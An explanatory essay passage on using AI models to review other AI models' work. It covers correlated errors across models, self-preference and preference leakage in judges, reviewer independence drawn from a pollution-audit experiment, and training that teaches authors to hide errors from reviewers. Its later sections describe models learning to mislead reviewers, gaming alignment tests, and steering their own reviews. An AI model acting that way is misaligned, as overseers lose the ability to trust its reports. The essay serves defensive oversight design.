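Withdrawing acceptances at random doesn't help, so MirageCheck's benefit doesn't come from strictness alone. But it rejects twice as many correct answers as ordinary review, and its acceptance still raises confidence in an answer by only seven percentage points. On MedXpert-QA, the set of expert-level questions, it rejected more wrong answers, but the correct answers it rejected cancelled out the gain.

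MirageCheck also requires many model requests, about nine per answer. But in a comparison on two of the question sets, it accepted fewer wrong answers (56%) than a majority vote of nine ordinary reviews (76%).

Most of the benefit seems to come from asking a specific question. In tests on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, removing the Contrast step raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%. Letting the observer see both answers while measuring raised it by only three points. Telling the Bind step which answer was the author's had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

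The idea should work better where a tool can make the measurement. If two sessions disagree about whether a function handles an empty list, someone can run it on an empty list. MirageCheck has to rely on the same model to read the image, so a model that can't locate the edge of the heart may also get the measurement wrong.

### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer needs the work, the requirements and the sources, but not the author's opinion of them, at least at first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this separation in Rethlas, an AI system for writing mathematical proofs. The agent that writes the proof keeps one continuous session, so it retains partial progress and dead ends. The agent that checks the proof starts a new session for every submission and sees only the proof and its references. The proof must end with the theorem in its exact original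 wording, which makes it harder for the writing agent to substitute an easier theorem.

The next table applies the same division to the cache that leaked one customer's entries to another.

| | Show | Withhold at first |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | "Customers must not see each other's entries" | "The key needs to include the customer's ID" |
| Work | The changed file and the code that uses it | "This fixes the leak, and I'm confident in it" |
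| Evidence | Test output and logs | The author's interpretation of them |
| Earlier reviews | Nothing | "Approved last time, 8 out of 10" |

Reading the author's diagnosis is risky because it narrows the reviewer's search. A reviewer who reads that the key lacked a customer ID will check whether the ID is now there. If the leak has a second cause, such as two requests arriving at once, the fix can pass that check and still fail the requirement.

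Reassuring or alarming text can also change a reviewer's verdict without making it more accurate. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) asked eight models to look for security flaws in the same code while varying the text around it. Some versions changed the impression of the author, some framed the change differently and some suggested a verdict in advance. The models' detection and false alarm rates rose and fell together, so the text affected how willing they were to report a flaw but did not make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. Three commercial review tools, including GitHub's Copilot code review, put the contributor's description in the same prompt as the code without separating the two.

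Earlier scores raise a similar problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compared judgements made with no history, with a note that the work was a revision, and with a record that included the previous score. It concluded that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. The record also contained other details, so the score may not account for the whole effect. Even so, a reviewer loses little by not seeing the score. A team that needs to know whether the author fixed the faults from the last round can check them separately, after a new reviewer has judged the whole work.

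A team can also withhold too much from the reviewer. A standard diff shows only three unchanged lines on either side of a code change, and *LAURA* (2025) points out that some faults are visible only in the surrounding code. A reviewer who sees a function without the code that calls it may approve something that fails in use, or flag a problem that the calling code already handles.

Extra material helps only if it bears on the question. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the top or bottom half. With no extra information, the models judged a proposed answer correctly in 48% of attempts. Giving them the region's true position along the relevant axis raised this to 57%. When they were given its true position along the irrelevant axis instead, they were correct in 44% of attempts. A reviewer checking a dosage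 in a report would likewise gain more from the page of the source that gives the dosage than from the whole file.

Logs need care because they often mix evidence with argument. Luo and colleagues' auditor did much better with logs and code than with the finished paper alone, so withholding the whole session would hide the kind of selection they found. The reviewer should see which commands the author ran, on which data and with what results, including discarded runs. The reviewer can read later why the author thought those runs didn't matter. With an AI author, a program can usually extract the commands and outputs from the session, which is safer than asking the author to summarise them.

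### Judging choices that depend on the author's reasons

Some choices look wrong until the author explains them. A programmer may keep a delay that looks useless because a device fails without it, and an analyst may leave out patients who withdrew their consent. A reviewer who never learns the reasons will raise false alarms, and may push the author into removing something the work needs. LAURA gives its reviewing model the author's description of a code change because it helps explain the change's purpose.

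This is a good objection to withholding the author's reasons permanently, but the reviewer can read them after recording its own verdict. It first examines the work against the requirements and sources, and records a verdict, its objections and any questions. It then reads the author's reasons and records a second verdict, stating what changed and why. The first verdict stays in the record, so whoever makes the final decision can see how much the author's reasons changed the reviewer's assessment. The same order makes sense for human reviewers, who may also find it hard to set aside a verdict they have already seen.

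The evidence for this order is indirect. In one baseline that Jin and colleagues tested, the reviewer wrote down what it saw in the image before reading the proposed answer. It accepted about 59% of wrong answers, compared with 71% to 73% for ordinary review, but it also rejected more correct ones. The experiment delayed the answer, not the author's reasons for it, so the benefit in other kinds of review could be larger or smaller.

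The author's explanation should remove an objection only if it gives the reviewer something to check. Suppose an analyst's script drops 12 of 400 patients and the reviewer objects. If the analyst says those patients withdrew their consent, the reviewer can look for the 12 withdrawals in the consent records. If the analyst says the 12 results were unusual and distorted the average, the reviewer can check whether a rule for excluding unusual results was in the study plan before anyone saw the data. Without such a rule, the objection stands, and the reviewer now has a reason to check the other exclusions too.

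## Choosing a reviewing model with different training

A fresh session of the author's model has the same knowledge and gaps as the author. *Cross-model review*, which gives the work to another model, usually from another developer, might avoid some of those gaps, and coding tools have started to offer it. GitHub (2026) announced in May that a review feature in its Copilot command-line tool uses a Claude model when a GPT model is doing the work, and a GPT model when Claude is. But models from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

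### What two models can share

The table adapts a list by Ghanem of the things that can make an author and a reviewer fail together.

| What the models share | How it produces a shared error | Does changing the developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same insecure habit from public code | Rarely, because developers train on much of the same public text |
| Base weights | Both descend from one model and keep its gaps | Often, but some developers build on other companies' models |
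| A common teacher | Both learned from a third model's answers, including the wrong ones | Not reliably, and developers seldom say |
| Later training | Both learned that confident, tidy answers earn high ratings | Mostly |
| Tools and prompts | Both search the same outdated document or follow the same mistaken instruction | No, because the team using the models usually chooses these |

Training data is the hardest of these to separate. If most public code leaves out a security check, a model trained on that code learns to leave it out, and a reviewing model trained on the same code learns to treat its absence as normal. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same coding errors. An attacker who plants bad examples in public code could also affect both models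 at once.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Many companies publish their models' weights, and others train them further, which is called *fine-tuning*. Training one model on another's output is called *distillation*. A model's name may not show that it was fine-tuned or distilled from another model. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its much larger R1. If a team used one of these to review a Qwen model's work, the two models might share the same base weights even though they carry different developers' names.

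Using a reviewer from a different developer helps most with errors that come from later training, since companies mostly collect their own ratings and run their own safety training. It doesn't help with errors that come from shared tools and prompts. If the shop's instructions tell both models that orders over $50 ship free, but the owner wants orders of exactly $50 to ship free too, a reviewer from any developer will approve the wrong code.

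### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their data covered more than 350 models, mostly from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random picks.

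Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models' wrong answers should match more often than random picking would predict. The 60% still matters for a reviewer that solves the problem itself and compares answers. If such a reviewer is also wrong on half the questions the author gets wrong, and their wrong answers match as often as on HELM, it will accept 30% of the author's errors. If both picked at random among three wrong options, it would accept about 17%.

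Kim and colleagues then examined what made pairs of models agree. On HELM, after controlling for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often. A one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy increased agreement by more than 5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8. Two accurate models from different companies can therefore share more errors than two weak models from the same company.

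Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain without a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

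Faulty answer keys may account for some of the agreement between accurate models. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become rarer.

Newer studies suggest that the problem remains. When models failed on questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and 6 of 200 in another. These counts are small but far higher than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, and the excess persisted in a pool with only one model from each developer.

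Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. Surprising events also raise the correlation, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

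### A measure of agreement on mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. It is calculated from the probability each model assigns to every option, or from its chosen answer if the probabilities aren't available. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if their errors fell on random questions and random wrong options. A score of 0 means observed agreement is no higher than chance agreement, and 1 is the maximum.

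Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 640 and would choose the same wrong answer on about 13, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 780 questions, CAPA is (0.780 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.37.

CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for question difficulty. If the two models answered the same 800 questions correctly and gave different wrong answers to the other 200, they would score 0.42, yet a reviewer that compared answers would catch every error. A high score is therefore a reason to check which errors the models share, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's miss rate.

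Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine models as they judged, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers to exam questions were correct. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

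Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models are more similar to each other, even when they come from different developers. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. These models are now old, and all the data came from questions with fixed answers. If the trend has continued, though, when one of the best models is the author, the strongest available reviewers will also be among the most similar to it.

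### Judges that prefer their own answers

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. It is easy to mistake for good judgement, because a model that ranks its own answer first may be right. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. Even models whose answers ranked near the bottom did this. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the bias.

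Self-preference varies with the model and task. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports it in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. In an earlier study that the paper cites, the same Claude model strongly favoured its own programming answers but marked down its own medical ones, biases that an average over several subjects could hide.

Choosing a different model from the same family may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. When the judge and author were different models built on Qwen, the judge favored the author's work in nine of 12 pairings. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong tendency for leading models to pass responses from their own family more often.

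These figures come from ranking answers, which differs from reviewing one finished piece of work, so none of them is a miss rate. The own-error effect in Jin and colleagues' study of medical images is more relevant to a reviewer. But if a team asks a model to choose the best of several drafts, self-preference affects which draft the team delivers.

### What models inherit through distillation

A judge may also favour a model that learned from its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They then trained separate copies of two smaller models on each large model's answers. The large models judged the answers of these "students" against each other.

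The *preference leakage score* compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the other teacher is. If the two students are equally good and both teachers are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means each teacher picks its own student in about 62% of comparisons. The last column of the table converts the other scores in the same way. All the rows are for the GPT and Gemini pair, with students based on Mistral-7B.

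| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score | Comparisons its own side wins |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| An older series from the same developer | 2.8% | 51% |

The preference was almost as strong after two rounds of distillation as after one (second row), which matters when tracing a model's ancestry. The last row is harder to interpret because the older judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, and a weak judge that chose almost at random would also score close to zero.

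Li and colleagues found almost no leakage when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3. Either model could still be biased, because the score is also zero if both judges share the same preference. Comparing two judges can therefore miss a bias they have in common.

The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a reviewer whether it recognises the author's work is a poor test. A small program trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Style seems to cause much of the leakage. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions with definite answers and higher on writing and programming.

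Distillation can also pass on traits that reading the training data would not reveal. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour can spread the same way.

However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model, so a reviewer with different base weights should avoid it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can pass to the student as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is unclear and the original study tested simple traits, such as favourite animals. None of these experiments showed that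 a blind spot for a particular kind of error passes from author to reviewer this way. A more ordinary risk is that the reviewer learns a teacher's wrong answers directly, which doesn't require the same base model.

### Gains from reviewing across families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested whether a reviewer from another model family works better in practice. They had 37 models solve and check problems from nine benchmarks, ranging from sudoku to social science. Their main measure was verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers the reviewer accepts minus the accuracy of all the author's answers. It also estimates how much accuracy would rise if the author kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer.

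For the strongest Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, gains were largest when they reviewed another family's work, smaller when they reviewed other models in their own family, and minimal when they reviewed their own work. Training the Qwen models to reason made them much better at solving problems, but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. The same training improved their reviews of other families' work.

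One likely reason is that these models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. This supports the selection argument that an author has already removed the errors it can see. However, the phrases show only that a model checked its work, and the check may have been poor.

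Part of the advantage of reviewing across families probably comes from weaker authors. When a strong model reviews work from other families, many of the authors are weaker than it is. Their work has more room for improvement, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak authors' errors are easier to detect. The family labels are also imperfect, since DeepSeek's smaller R1 models have Qwen and Llama base weights.

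In a second analysis that relied less on those labels, Lu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the author's and reviewer's solutions were, and compared this with the reviewer's errors. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from authors whose solutions resembled their own. Among the 108 pairs from different families, those with more similar solutions tended to have smaller gains. Weak authors may also write solutions that are less similar to the reviewer's, so this analysis doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

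The gains also varied by task, and were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For factual work, giving the reviewer a reliable source may therefore help more than changing the model.

### Capability against difference

An outside reviewer may find more errors because it differs from the author or because it is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to compare these two explanations. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Claude and three outside models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash) then reviewed the work. Song also varied what the reviewers saw, which brought the total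 to 900 review sessions.

Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). Most of this improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. On the 29 pieces of work where the mixed pair could be compared with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

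A typical review by the lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 20% to 24% of the errors, compared with 27% for a fresh session of Claude and 38% to 40% for GPT-5.4. Gemini's findings overlapped least with Claude's. The two models both found 37% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. But a reviewer that finds few errors will share few with any other reviewer, so low overlap is not a good enough reason to choose it.

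Reviewers' performance also depended on the kind of work. Fresh sessions of Claude scored best on code, while every outside reviewer beat every Claude condition on tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance. Outside models also raised some false alarms of their own. About 9% of their unmatched findings seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of those the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. Giving reviewers current documentation would probably prevent many of these errors.

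There are good reasons to treat the main figures with caution:

- The records of Claude's reviews are weak. A Claude session transcribed them into files without keeping the raw output. Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.
- A program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could give credit for naming the right line but the wrong problem. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, while 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in Claude's first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings.
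- Both headline percentages are the highest in their range. Other combinations of runs gave 45% to 57% for the mixed pair and 30% to 43% for two fresh sessions. The mixed pair still came out ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

The errors also weren't accidental mistakes by Claude. Different training should matter most for catching mistakes the author didn't notice, and the experiment doesn't measure how often either reviewer misses those.

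In a separate experiment, *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) tested two models in both roles. Shu collected seven answers from one model to each of 190 mathematics problems, then replaced one of the seven votes with a vote from the other model. The replacement can change the result only where a single vote decides it. In those cases, a vote from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 24.2 percentage points. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o-mini's vote lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 11.2 points. The two models were just as different both times, so difference alone can't explain the gain.

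Shu used the answer key to mark each vote as right or wrong, which nobody can do in ordinary use. When the models voted on the actual answers instead, the benefit from the stronger model remained, but the loss from the weaker one shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. Extra votes from the original model made no reliable difference.

In one of Shu's coding tests, GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time overall, about the same as the model it was helping, but only 36% of the time on the contested cases. There were just 14 contested cases, so the exact figure means little. Overall accuracy was still a poor guide here, so a team choosing a reviewer should check how well it does on the cases where the author model tends to fail.

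### A stronger similar reviewer or a weaker different one

The choice depends on two numbers that earlier sections introduced. A reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors equals its miss rate on planted errors multiplied by the coincident-failure ratio. A weaker reviewer with different training therefore catches more of the author's errors only if

its miss rate on planted errors ÷ the stronger reviewer's < the stronger reviewer's ratio ÷ its own ratio

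The table uses invented figures and assumes that the author is right 80% of the time.

| Reviewer | Misses on planted errors | Coincident-failure ratio | Misses on author's errors | Correct work passed | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, similar | 20% | 2.5 | 50% | 90% | 88% |
| Somewhat weaker, different | 35% | 1.2 | 42% | 85% | 89% |
| Much weaker, different | 50% | 1.2 | 60% | 80% | 84% |

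Here the different reviewer can miss about twice as many planted errors as the similar one (2.5 ÷ 1.2) before it loses its advantage on the author's errors. But false alarms also matter, and a weak reviewer that compares answers with its own will reject correct work on problems it can't solve. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind underrated every model more accurate than themselves. The better reviewer is the one whose acceptance raises confidence most, provided the team can tolerate its false alarms.

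Without those measurements, a sensible default is the most capable model that has different base weights from the author and no known teacher in common with it. If every such model is clearly weaker than the author's model, a fresh session of the author's model is probably the better single reviewer, especially for code. This default is based mainly on Song's experiment and Lu and colleagues' comparisons, so the results of a small test on the author's past mistakes should override it.

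Comparing models' ordinary writing may help to choose between candidates of similar ability. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together. After adjusting for length and for how often each character appeared, they found that pairs of models whose writing had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The method needs no answer key and no information about training. The average correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was only about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and meaning, which is enough to break a tie but not to make up for a large gap in ability.

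Any choice of reviewing model can go out of date quickly. A developer may replace the model behind a name, or distil the next version from the same teacher as the author's model, without saying so. A reviewer chosen for code may also be the wrong one for documents. Even a good choice leaves errors that neither model finds. In Song's main comparison, Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 of the 150 planted errors.

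## Removing the reviewer's reasons to approve

A reviewer can find an error and still approve the work. Approval may make the author more likely to hire it again, or its training may have rewarded agreement. Choosing a capable reviewer with different training doesn't solve this, because the reviewer has already found the error.

Suppose the reviewer that passes 90% of correct work and 30% of wrong work is rewarded for approving, and so reverses half of its rejections. It now passes 95% of correct work and 65% of wrong work. If the author is right 80% of the time, an acceptance raises confidence to 85%, compared with 92% without the reward. If the reviewer reverses all its rejections, confidence stays at 80%, however good it is at finding errors.

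### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds of independence from the developer. Ghanem notes that under the standard, a check is independent only if the organisation doing it has all three.

| Kind | What it requires | What it prevents | How an AI review can lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not build the work form their own view of the problem | The reviewer inherits the author's misreading | The reviewer receives the author's summary instead of the requirement |
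| Managerial | The reviewer chooses what to examine and reports without the author's approval | The author steers the review away from weak spots or holds back a bad result | A coding agent starts its own reviewer and writes its instructions |
| Financial | Someone other than the author controls the review budget | The author drops a reviewer that finds too much | A team with a deadline pays for the review and picks the model |

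Managerial independence is easy to overlook when software runs the review. Suppose the shop's coding agent asks a second model to "check that orders above $50 ship free". This request repeats the agent's misreading of the requirement, and the agent may also decide whether anyone sees the reviewer's objections. A program that the agent can't change should, for safety, start the review, supply the owner's original requirement and send the verdict to whoever decides on release.

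Ghanem objects that these organisational conditions are a substitute for statistical independence. Two companies can meet all three and still miss the same errors because they license the same model. This is a fair criticism of relying on the standard alone.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on paying reviewers comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, certain factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the factory hires and pays.

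The scheme already had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

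The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of the violations. Even if they never reported a compliant plant as over the limit, a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%.

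The experiment covered 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small margin.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
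- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

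Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the researchers compared reports from the same firm, those written under the new rules were still more truthful. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment changed all the parts at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat readings do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and a bribe can undo the effect of higher pay if nobody checks the readings. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

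### What carries over to AI reviewers

Random assignment of reviewers carries over easily to AI review. Suppose a team can keep trying reviewers until one approves. It has three reviewers who make mistakes independently, and each approves 30% of wrong work and 90% of correct work. Then 66% of wrong work eventually passes. If the team was 80% confident that the work was correct, an approval raises its confidence to 86%, instead of the 92% it would reach with a single reviewer. The team can prevent this by having a program choose the reviewer at random and by keeping every verdict, including rejections.

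For a model, the equivalent of the flat fee is a review budget. A model without enough time or computing power to run tests and open sources can do little except read the work and judge whether it looks right. It is like an auditor paid 24,000 rupees for a job that costs 40,000. The budget also shouldn't depend on the verdict. If a rejection requires a page of justification and an approval takes one word, approving uses less of the budget.

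Repeat checks may be the most useful part to copy. A team can send a random fifth of reviewed work to a slower, more reliable check, such as having an expert reproduce the result, without telling the author or the reviewer which pieces it will pick. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same place, but much AI-generated work has nothing comparable to measure, so even the second check may depend on judgement.

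Bonuses and the threat of losing a certificate don't carry over directly to an AI reviewer, because nobody pays a deployed model by the verdict. Any tendency to approve comes from its training and instructions. The company that sells it may also have a reason to make it lenient, since customers may stop using a reviewer that blocks a lot of their work. If the reviewer does poorly on the repeat checks, a team can replace it or ask its developer to retrain it.

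The experiment also provides little evidence about reviewers that can't find an error. The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure pollution, so better incentives could improve their reports quickly. An AI reviewer that has misread the requirement the same way the author did will approve the wrong work even if it has nothing to gain. If a reviewer names the flaw when asked a neutral question about that part of the work, but approves the same flaw in its usual review, the incentive or the instructions are a more likely cause than inability.

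### When the verdict becomes the author's reward

The plants in Gujarat responded to honest audits by polluting less. An AI author can also respond to its reviewer if it is trained on the reviewer's verdicts. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. For tasks without an answer key, developers can use a reviewing model's verdict as the score. Training then favours both correct work and any error the reviewer accepts.

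Suppose an author produces 800 correct pieces and 200 wrong ones. The reviewer rejects 140 of the wrong pieces and passes the other 60, whose errors it can't detect. During training, the author stops making the errors that lower its reward. Half of the 140 rejected pieces become correct, and the other half now contain errors the reviewer can't detect. The author also learns to present correct work as the reviewer likes, so the reviewer no longer rejects correct pieces.

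| Stage of training | Correct pieces | Wrong pieces rejected | Wrong pieces passed | Share of all work passed | Confidence after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 140 | 60 | 78% | 92% |
| Halfway | 835 | 70 | 95 | 89% | 89% |
| After | 870 | 0 | 130 | 100% | 87% |

The author has improved from 80% correct to 87%, though the approval rate makes the improvement look much larger. More than twice as many errors now get past the reviewer, and an approved piece has an 87% chance of being correct, the same as an unreviewed one. Someone who still used the reviewer's old error rates would put that chance at 95%.

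Even if training had corrected all 140 rejected pieces, making 94% of the work correct, the reviewer's approval would add nothing because the reviewer would pass every piece. Training has put the reviewer's knowledge into the author, which is a good use of it, but as in the selection argument, the same reviewer can't then certify the result. How many errors training fixes and how many it hides from the reviewer probably depends on which change is easier to learn.

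Mason and Anand prove a related result for claims that a reviewer can't practically check. In their example of the Yamamoto study, the reviewer gives the same reward whether or not the study exists, so training on that reward can't teach the model to describe the study only when it is real. They add that reviewers usually prefer a plausible answer to an admission of ignorance, so the reward favours invention. They limit their result to checks on deployed systems, because people who prepare training data may have time to check each example properly. But the reasoning seems to apply to any reward that nobody has verified.

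Older experiments show the effect directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large scoring model as the ground truth. They trained other models to imitate its scores, then optimised author models to raise the imitated scores. Those scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave human reviewers three to ten minutes per answer. Training on rewards that stood in for human approval made the models no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

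The models in both experiments are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply now, but the underlying concern is still current. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the tests that companies use to measure alignment, or how well a model's aims match what its developers intended. Cotra also notes that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", as thezvi puts it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If graders reward reasoning that looks acceptable, a reviewer learns less from later finding it acceptable.

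### A reviewer kept out of training

The usual remedy is a second reviewer whose verdicts never count towards the author's reward. In the example, the trained author makes 130 errors that the first reviewer can't see. If a second reviewer misses 40% of them and passes 90% of correct work, its acceptance raises confidence that the work is correct from 87% to 94%. It also reveals the problem by passing only about 84% of the work, while the first reviewer passes all of it. If the gap between their pass rates grows during training, that suggests the author is learning to satisfy the first reviewer rather than to do the task. The second reviewer should be trained differently from both the author and the first reviewer, or it may miss the same errors as the first.

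Keeping the second reviewer's verdicts out of the reward doesn't protect it completely, because a team can still use those verdicts to choose which author to release. For example, the team might train two versions of the author and release the one whose work the second reviewer rejects less often.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces per 1,000 | 130 | 150 |
| Share the second reviewer misses | 40% | 60% |
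| Wrong pieces rejected | 78 | 60 |
| Correct pieces rejected | 87 | 85 |
| Wrong pieces that escape | 52 | 90 |

The team picks version B, which makes more errors, but ones that are harder to detect. Nobody trained on the second reviewer's verdicts, but using them to choose a version has a similar effect. One choice between two versions may do little harm, but as the team compares dozens of versions over a year, the winner becomes more likely to owe part of its score to errors the reviewer misses. The same happens more slowly if engineers read the reviewer's objections and adjust the training data until the objections stop.

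A team can slow this decay by using the second reviewer only for important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and by recording each use. The team can tell the people who run the training whether the model passed but withhold the individual objections, although this makes it harder for them to fix the model. If the reviewer finds a fault too serious to withhold, they should fix it and then test the model with a fresh reviewer. The team can also use the repeat checks described above to see whether the second reviewer's miss rate has gone up.

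Mechanical checkers stay more reliable when the author is trained against them, at least for the properties they cover. Persuasive writing has no effect on Lean's kernel, but an author could learn to exploit a bug in the kernel or a formal statement that is too weak.

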